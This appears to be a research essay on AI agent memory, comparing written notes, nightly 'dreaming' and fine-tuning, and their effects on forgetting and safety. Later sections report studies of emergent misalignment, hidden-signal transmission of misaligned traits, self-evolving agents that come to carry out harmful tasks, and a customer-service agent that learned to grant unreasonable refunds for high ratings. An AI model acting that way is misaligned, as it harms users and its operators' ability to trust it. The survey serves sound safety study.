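A written note can keep the evidence for a lesson, which is lost when the lesson is trained into the weights. If the software agent's owners store "start the database first" in a file, with links to the six logs behind it, anyone who doubts the rule can check the logs. The owners can correct the rule by editing one line. Adding the note doesn't change the weights, so it can't make the model forget old abilities. And because the model reads the note in its context window, it can infer the reverse of a stated relation or combine the note with other facts, which it often fails to do with information learned through fine-tuning.

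The difficulty with notes is writing good ones. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that a model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

### Rereading the day's records

In 2025, researchers at the software company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed doing some of this work during idle time. In their method, sleep-time compute, a model reads and reorganises its stored text between a user's requests. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, explains that this leaves the model less to do when the next request arrives. The software agent could compare its six logs overnight and start the next morning by reading the resulting sentence.

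Anthropic calls its version "dreaming", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported its launch on 6 May. A model reads transcripts of past sessions and the existing notes on a schedule. It looks for recurring mistakes and useful patterns, then corrects, merges and reorganises the notes. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Unlike Behrouz and colleagues' phase of the same name, this process does not change the model's weights.

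The system has four layers: the transcripts, the notes, linked pages organised by topic like a wiki, and a text that the model reads at the start of every session. This last text has to be short because it takes up space in the context window and any mistake in it affects every session.

Anthropic tested the notes on a series of database questions. Each question started a new session, and after each one Claude learned the right answer and could write a note. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026) reports that notes raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, filled its folder with untested guesses and often didn't read them. Its score almost doubled when Anthropic told it to read its notes first and test its guesses, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the experiments.

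The best-known comparison comes from the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one badge. The much newer Claude Fable 5 had four badges and only ten files, one of which was an overview. Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character, and these kept going out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without moving in the game. Fable 5 mostly recorded what the screen didn't show, such as plans and rules it had worked out.

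This doesn't show that fewer notes are better, because Fable 5 is a stronger model and might have won more badges without any notes. Some of its rules may also be wrong. After failing seven times to catch one creature, it changed the rhythm of its button presses, caught the creature on the next attempt and recorded the new rhythm as a rule. Catching creatures in the game depends partly on chance, so that attempt might have worked with the old rhythm too.

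Another Pokémon test is more informative about dreaming. Claude had noted that a landmark stood east of a mountain when it was to the west. With that note, it fell down the same one-way slope three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes, which compared them with the transcripts and corrected the mistake. This time Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city. 机器之心 describes only one run of each kind, but the example shows why transcripts are worth keeping, since without them dreaming would have had nothing to check the note against.

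The largest test used about 350,000 files from a software company that Anthropic had bought. Agents running Claude Opus 5 read the files and built a wiki over 128 sessions. Anthropic then graded answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria.

| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

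The wiki was worse than search when used alone, and seems to have helped mainly by showing where to look. It also reduced token use by about 20,000 per question, not counting the 128 sessions needed to build it. An eight-point difference on 25 questions is weak evidence. The files were also company documents, so the test measured how well Claude organises them rather than how well it learns from its own experience.

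In a test on company mergers, where more than half of the 24 questions required several documents, the wiki scored 87 per cent and search scored 73. The wiki brought no clear gain on another task, where a single document usually held the answer. In one small test, the wiki was 1.77 times as large as the documents it was meant to condense.

### How good records became bad lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeatedly rewriting notes can make a model perform worse than it would with no notes. Some of their tests used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. They chose 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, and had a model turn the correct solutions into written lessons. GPT-5.4 then tried the same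 puzzles again with the lessons in its context window.

GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them, but it solved only 52.6 per cent after ten rounds when it updated them after each puzzle. The paper's main text shows that GPT-5.4 still solved about 54 per cent of the puzzles, although the abstract says it "fails on 54%".

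Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved can exaggerate a later fall, because some of the successes may have been lucky. Luck can't be the whole explanation here, because the other schedule used the same puzzles and showed no fall. A larger test gives a better idea of the effect's size. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 per cent without notes and 38.5 per cent with lessons from the tenth round.

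The pattern was similar in text-based household games. Lessons were most useful when the model wrote them separately for each type of task, less useful when it pooled all the types in one update, and least useful when it updated them in small batches. The records were the same each time, so the differences came from how the model processed them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what the model could do at each update, again using ARC-AGI puzzles.

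| What the model did at each update | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The model seems to have lost the most accuracy by reading its own flawed lessons and basing new ones on them. Forbidding edits and deletions raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20. The researchers, however, call rewriting the most damaging step.

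Zhang's web page *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* gives an example of how repeated rewriting can remove useful detail from notes. An early note for puzzles that required recolouring the largest object mentioned "max size". After 50 rewrites, the note mentioned only finding the maximum of some numerical attribute. Other notes mixed rules from different types of puzzle or left out the conditions under which a rule applied.

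The original solutions did better because they still contained these details. A model that can see the solutions can also decide which details matter after seeing the new puzzle, whereas a model writing a lesson has to decide beforehand. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let agents choose between keeping solutions and writing lessons, the agents mostly kept solutions. Preventing the agents from writing lessons did no harm, but when they had only the lessons, their accuracy fell back to the level without notes.

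Original records did not always work best. On tasks involving everyday apps, two of four models did best with written lessons. An agent also cannot keep adding records to its context window for ever. The effect of notes varied among newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without notes, peaked at 80 and fell to 68 after 400 steps of managing its own notes. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and ended at 48, so its notes still helped.

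These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because its dreaming process keeps the transcripts and checks the notes against them, whereas in the worst condition here the lessons replaced the evidence. Agents could also consult the original files throughout the 128 sessions over which Anthropic's wiki improved.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a blog post for the vendor Hatchery, argues that agents should wait to condense their logs until someone asks a question. Kumar reports that an agent searching its complete log with database queries matches or beats specialised memory systems, and that strong models gain nothing further from dreaming. But an agent still has to find the right record. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before each task. Those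 entries included the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions.

### Ten nights of dreaming

Zou's experiment from November 2026 tested nightly rewriting of notes by an agent that couldn't keep everything. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it updated its notes from that day's transcript, under a size limit that rose from 19,500 tokens to 117,000. By the end, it answered 76 per cent of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14 per cent for an agent that kept only the most recent messages that fitted under the limit.

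The notes also helped with new tasks. In one history, the user had at most 15 minutes at a time but never asked for short plans. The agent acted on facts like this in 64 per cent of tasks similar to the original conversations and 53 per cent of different ones, compared with 8 per cent without the rewrite.

So dreaming is much better than throwing away old messages, but the test didn't compare it with the alternative Kumar recommends, which is letting the agent search the full transcripts. Recall was also no worse for older material. This doesn't contradict Zhang, Lin and colleagues, since ten updates may be too few for errors to build up.

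Zou mainly wanted to test the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's idea that dreams distort experience to stop the brain overfitting to recent events. Before some of the rewrites, Zou inserted passages from *Moby-Dick* into the transcript or replaced details with plausible but wrong ones. Neither change helped the agent with new tasks. Claude recognised the *Moby-Dick* passages as out of place and left them out of its notes, but it stored the wrong details as facts. When Zou altered 40 per cent of messages, recall fell to 60 per cent. Even when the correct answer survived elsewhere in the transcript, the agent gave it only 40 per cent of the time. Checking notes against transcripts can therefore correct a bad note, but it helps much less if the transcript itself is wrong.

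### Notes and weights compared

| | Written notes, weights fixed | Experience trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Anyone can read the notes | Engineers have to question the model |
| Correction | Edit the note and any copies | Train again and check for side effects |
| Deletion | Remove the note, its copies and the transcript | Retrain from a version that never had the fact |
| Cost | Reading and searching in every session | Mostly training, before the session starts |
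| Capacity | Storage is cheap, but the context window and search limit its use | The number of weights sets a limit |
| Skills that are hard to put into words | The model needs examples in view | Training can use the examples directly |

The clearest advantage of notes is that people can inspect them. A reader can see what the model has been told, though she can't be sure the model will follow it. If the false lesson about hmac.new() were trained into an adapter instead, someone would find it only if they happened to ask the model about it.

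Being able to correct notes helps only if someone does it. In *The State of Agent Memory*, a newsletter sponsored by a company that sells agent memory, Bronsdon (2026) cites a test in which all the stored facts had changed. An agent that kept adding notes scored 0.21, an agent with no memory scored 0.31, and one that retired outdated notes scored 0.95.

Information can sometimes be deleted from weights. Dennis and colleagues' system rebuilds its adapter every night, so an engineer could remove a fact from the system's list and from the source transcripts before the next training run. This works only because the system also keeps a written record. A company that trains its main model on one log after another and discards the logs has no simple way to remove a single lesson.

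Preparing notes and adapters can cost similar amounts. Dennis and colleagues spent about five dollars a night on adapters. Zou's 30 runs with notes cost about 1,990 dollars in calls to Claude, or roughly 66 dollars for each run of ten nights, including the tests. But Zou's agent then had to read its entire memory, eventually 117,000 tokens, at the start of each day, while an adapter takes up no space in the context window. For an agent that starts thousands of short sessions a day, this difference could matter more than the cost of training.

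### Patterns that no note states

The case for training is that a frozen model can learn only from what it can read, and some patterns are too faint or too widely scattered for anyone to write down. Suppose the software agent has 10,000 logs, and 40 small signs, such as the hour or the name of a changed file, each raise the odds of a failed test by 5 per cent. None of them deserves a note. But if they are independent and all occur together, they multiply the odds by

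1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7

The probability of a failure then rises from about 9 per cent (odds of one to ten) to 41 per cent (odds of seven to ten). Training on all the logs can make a tiny change to the weights for each sign, and these changes add up. A model that writes notes would first have to notice the pattern, and no single context window could hold all the evidence. Practical skills may raise the same problem, since people who ride a bicycle well can rarely write down how they balance.

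An agent that can run programs could partly solve this problem by analysing its logs statistically and saving the result as a small program for later sessions. It would still have to suspect that the logs contained a pattern and choose suitable measurements.

Unlike Suri and Manocha's CLAM, most current training systems don't use this advantage of weights, because their training text includes only patterns that the language model has put into words. For practical skills, the evidence from Cortex is mixed. Training worked better than reading a summary in household games but not in simulated customer service.

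Dennis and colleagues' adapter beat repeated summaries, but nobody compared it with a searchable copy of the conversation or with notes made from the same extracted facts. Latent learning is also still an argument for stored records.

### Which brain would this be?

Kumar compares today's agents to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs, notes and tattoos. In the usual comparison with the brain, a network's weights correspond to the neocortex, so an agent with fixed weights is like a brain whose neocortex has stopped learning. The agent's notes can contain general knowledge, but it has to read them each time it needs that knowledge.

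These arrangements resemble different views of memory in what they do with the original, regardless of where they store the general version. A company that trains a model on its logs and then deletes them matches the transfer view. Dreaming that keeps the transcripts is closer to the transformation view, in which detailed and general traces coexist. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even closer match, an agent called Hippocam that makes its older history steadily more abstract but keeps the original messages. When a summary is not enough, the agent can open more detailed versions and, if necessary, the original. Hippocam matched or beat the best of six other systems on seven of eight measures.

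An agent that stores only logs and works out its answers from them resembles Hintzman's MINERVA 2. An agent that writes lessons from some experiences and leaves others as records produces the two outcomes that the selective view requires. However, current agents choose which experiences to turn into lessons by how useful they seem, instead of measuring what is predictable.

### A fair test

A direct comparison would start several copies of one model with the same transcripts. One copy would search the transcripts, another would read notes written from them, and a third would have both. A fourth would train on the same notes, and a fifth on the transcripts. The last two would show whether an advantage came from the weights or from the model that wrote the notes. All the copies would get the same amount of computing for preparation and for answering, since otherwise a better score might only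 reflect more computing.

The records would have to arrive over hundreds of updates, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues' agents often improved before they got worse. Some facts should change along the way, and the experimenters should ask for others to be deleted. They should plant patterns too faint to see in any single transcript, and include questions that nobody could have anticipated when writing the notes. They should test the trained copies on unrelated tasks to see what the training had damaged.

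Zou plans to do part of this by training a small open model each night on the same kind of simulated days. But in the first experiment, the notes were kept by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. Unless the small model is also tested with notes, a difference in scores could come from the difference between the models rather than from training, as it could in the Pokémon comparison.

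## What repeated consolidation loses, distorts or changes

A company that trained its software agent every night would change the agent's weights 365 times a year. If the agent lost 0.5 per cent of what was left of some old ability each night, and nothing restored the loss, only 16 per cent of that ability would remain after a year. This loss could easily go unnoticed in an experiment with ten or even fifty updates. Errors could also build up in what the agent has learned, and its behaviour could change in ways that nobody thought to test.

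### Why some training forgets less

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, which copies answers that somebody else has written, the model's score on each skill dropped quickly once training moved on to another. Ordinary fine-tuning on just one of the skills also lowered models' scores on general tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming. McCloskey and Cohen's addition network had failed in much the same way in 1989.

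Models forget less when they learn from answers they have written themselves, a method called on-policy training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. They trained dozens of versions of a smaller model and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning sharply reduced them, even when it improved maths only slightly.

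Their explanation is that most tasks have many right answers, and some are closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose that when the website's tests fail, the software agent starts the database with one command 60 per cent of the time, uses another equally good command 20 per cent of the time, and does something useless the other 20 per cent. If training rewards both good commands equally, the agent ends up using them 75 and 25 per cent of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of its new behaviour from its old is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If it instead copies the records of an engineer who always used the second command, the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both methods train the agent to start the database every time, but copying the engineer moves it much further from the original model.

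To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothes, then trained it further only on telling even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct. They measured the divergence in the other direction, from the old behaviour to the new, because this gave slightly better predictions. This divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whichever training method they used. In language models it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

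The answers a network is trained on seem to affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used ordinary fine-tuning with the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They don't know why a larger divergence from the original answers on the new task damages old knowledge, and they did not test the largest models.

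An older remedy, elastic weight consolidation, protects individual weights. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) · Σ *Fᵢ* · (*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²

Here *wᵢ*\* is the value of weight *i* before the new training, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If *F* is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. But changes in the weights predict forgetting poorly. Even when Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal scaled each change by the weight's importance in this way, the changes accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network.

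An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can still interfere with old abilities while in use. Cortex lost stored facts when its developers removed replay, even with earlier updates frozen.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and most logs don't include one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues therefore used on-policy context distillation, in which only the teacher could read a worked example. With this method, the model learned all three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models forgot more when they trained on a similar teacher's answers as fixed text, so having the student write the answers seems to matter.

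The method also produced more usable knowledge. After training on questions about natural disasters from 2025, the model correctly answered 98 per cent of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. It scored 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 7 per cent after training on the articles themselves. The better method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and did not work well on a model with 3 billion weights. It also still caused some loss of old abilities.

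On-policy self-distillation can also make a model less likely to check its work. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used it on five models that reason at length before they answer. The teacher had the full solution to each maths problem in its context window. All five models then did worse on competition problems, and the smallest model's score fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent.

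A teacher model that can see the solution rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student model learns to avoid these words and reconsiders less often. The trained models did as well as before or better when their reasoning was kept short, but worse when they could reason for longer. The decline was smaller when the teacher saw only the final answer. The smallest model improved when trained with a larger teacher that saw no solution, but got worse when the same teacher saw the solution.

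The software agent faces this risk because a teacher that has just read six logs about a stopped database has no reason to look for another cause. A student trained to match it might start the database and skip the check that would have revealed a full disk. On-policy training may not always prevent forgetting either. *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study in which self-distillation increased forgetting when training continued over a series of tasks.

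People have an advantage over models that doesn't depend on how their brains learn, because daily life keeps them practising old skills while they learn new ones. Someone who spends a year learning a new job still talks, reads and cooks every day, but she may well lose a language she learned at school and never speaks. A model's training covers old skills only if somebody has included them in the training data.

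### Rare cases disappear first

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which can happen when each model trains on text written by the one before it. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output no longer resembles the original data. In one of their examples, models continued a passage about medieval architecture, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

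Chance alone can remove rare cases. Suppose the website's tests have failed 100 times, 98 times because the database was down and twice because the disk was full. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new logs, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model. There is a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, chance that none of the new logs mentions a full disk, in which case no later model can learn about full disks. Otherwise the next model learns from however many such logs there are, perhaps one or three, and they can disappear in the same way when it writes its own logs. The chance that they have disappeared is just over 50 per cent within five generations and about 70 per cent within ten.

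Keeping the original records prevents much of this. In the example, the two real logs would be in the training data every time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, worked out the difference for a simple linear model. If new data replaces the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times as large as after one. If new data joins the old, the contribution of generation *n* shrinks as 1/*n*², and the total never exceeds

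1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

Some of the text in an agent's logs can serve as real data. The agent wrote the commands and explanations, but the website's computers produced the error messages and test results, which record a failed repair even if the agent believed it had worked. Lessons and practice dialogues keep much less of this outside evidence, so it is safer to start each round of training from the original logs than from last month's lessons or from what the trained model can still reproduce.

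Dennis and colleagues return to their saved conversations in every cycle, so a detail invented for one night's practice dialogues can't become the source for the next night's. Spens and Burgess didn't have this protection when they trained Mistral on its own reconstructions. But Claude wrote the saved conversations in the Dennis experiment, including the computer's side, so they contained no outside evidence. In a real session, running hmac.new() would have shown that the function exists.

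People distort their memories too, as Bartlett's students did, but they can correct some mistakes when they encounter the things they remember again. If the museum-goer comes to believe that the museum shuts on Tuesdays, she will discover her mistake the next time she goes on a Monday and finds it closed. This works only for beliefs that she acts on. If she misremembers the colour of the sky, nothing she does later is likely to reveal the mistake. Similarly, a test run can expose an agent's wrong command but may not expose a wrong explanation of why the right command worked.

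### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the new data was harmless. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a stranger effect, which they first reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They trained a model to write computer code with security flaws. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes said, for example, that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

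Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They compared copies of each model trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, to rule out general effects of fine-tuning. In one test, the models completed a sentence beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In one case, the copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

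The misalignment appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. Stopping training just before it appeared kept 93 per cent of the new skill on average. Early stopping is awkward for anyone who wants to train memories into a model, because Dennis and colleagues got their best results well after it would have ended training. Their dialogues contained ordinary technical advice, not insecure code, so the extra training may have done no harm. But they acknowledge that they did not measure whether their training changed the model's refusals or other safety behaviour.

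Insecure code is only one of the triggers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets, including wrong financial advice, and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of its training. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

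A rise from 10 to 40 per cent would therefore score 0.33. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because the model also did almost 7 points worse on tests of general skill. Qwen's score may have a technical cause, because the adapter reached the attention layers in only a quarter of the model's network.

Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on good answers to the same questions, and the models' scores hardly changed. Harmless training therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, even if it did so for the models of 2023. But a single overall score can miss a real change. After training on insecure code, none of the models' answers to the eight questions from the original work counted as misaligned, but their scores for discrimination rose by 0.18 on average.

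Most of an agent's logs would be ordinary work with some mistakes, unlike a dataset made entirely of bad code. But removing the visible mistakes may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. If an agent has already begun to behave badly, training it on its own text could make the change permanent, and people reading the text might not notice.

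### Agents that learn to act and stop refusing

The most direct evidence comes from agents that learn from their own experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that set themselves programming problems and then trained on them. The training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, yet over 200 steps the models became steadily more likely to comply with harmful requests. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent. Another agent, which had taught itself to use a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

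The problem also occurred when the model's weights were frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent write down strategies from its past work and read them before new tasks. After three rounds, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. When they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, the figure rose to 66.9 per cent.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the notes or just the longer prompt was responsible. Their agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, and no weights changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks in a web browser. As a control, they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that some of the agents carried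 out.

| Model | No stored experience | Stored experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The agents' experience consisted of examples of completing tasks, which apparently made them more willing to act. More examples made the problem worse, and no agent returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless tasks.

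In a set of household tasks, between 18 and 39 per cent of the newly unsafe responses occurred mainly because the agent had learned the right output format from the examples. Before that, it had failed at those tasks rather than refused them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more robust. Still, the results show that harmless notes can change an agent's behaviour without any training.

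Feedback from the outside world can make an agent's conduct worse. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to favour refunds, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The rating was real external feedback, but it came from the customer who received the refund. A human clerk could learn the same lesson from grateful customers, but her manager would eventually check the total refunded. An agent would need a similar check.

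### Keeping the lessons outside the agent

In *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose storing what an agent learns in a separate table so that the agent itself stays the same. Their proposal is intended for robots in hospitals and factories, which an inspector may have to recertify after any change.

Their example is a robot that picks up glass cups. In a week it fails three times with a grip of 15 newtons and succeeds 12 times with 25. Each attempt goes into a log that the system can add to but never edit. A fixed program groups the attempts by skill, object and setting, counts the successes, and writes one row to the table: for glass cups, use 25 newtons, with a confidence of 0.83 from 15 observations. The row points back to the log, and rerunning the program on the same log always gives the same table. The robot's planning software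 can read the table but can't change it.

A separate file, the manifest, lists what the inspector certified. The system computes a hash from it, a short code that would change if anything in the file changed. Because the table is not in the manifest, learning cannot change the hash. Qin and colleagues present this as a proof, though it follows directly from which file they chose to check.

The test of this idea used 1,000 simulated decisions, repeated ten times. Robots that used the table made about 80 per cent fewer unsuccessful attempts than robots that tried every grasp, because they declined objects they usually dropped. They also missed about 13 per cent of the grasps that would have succeeded. The test did not measure safety.

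The agent is unchanged only in a narrow sense. Qin and colleagues say that new facts leave it "operationally changed", and they warn that its behaviour may drift over the years. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the weights also stayed the same, so a hash of them would have matched before and after, yet the agents became more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Rows of counts offer fewer ways for this to go wrong than free text does, and the robot's software still checks every action against its safety rules, but the rows are also records of how to get things done.

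Because the table is separate, an engineer can remove it if the robot starts to behave badly, restore the earlier behaviour and trace the bad advice to particular events. An engineer can also remove an adapter to restore the earlier behaviour, but can't trace the bad advice in the same way. An inspector could also require a second hash for the table and repeat the safety tests whenever the table changed. With people, by contrast, nobody can remove what a clerk has learned from a year in a job and see how she would have behaved without it.
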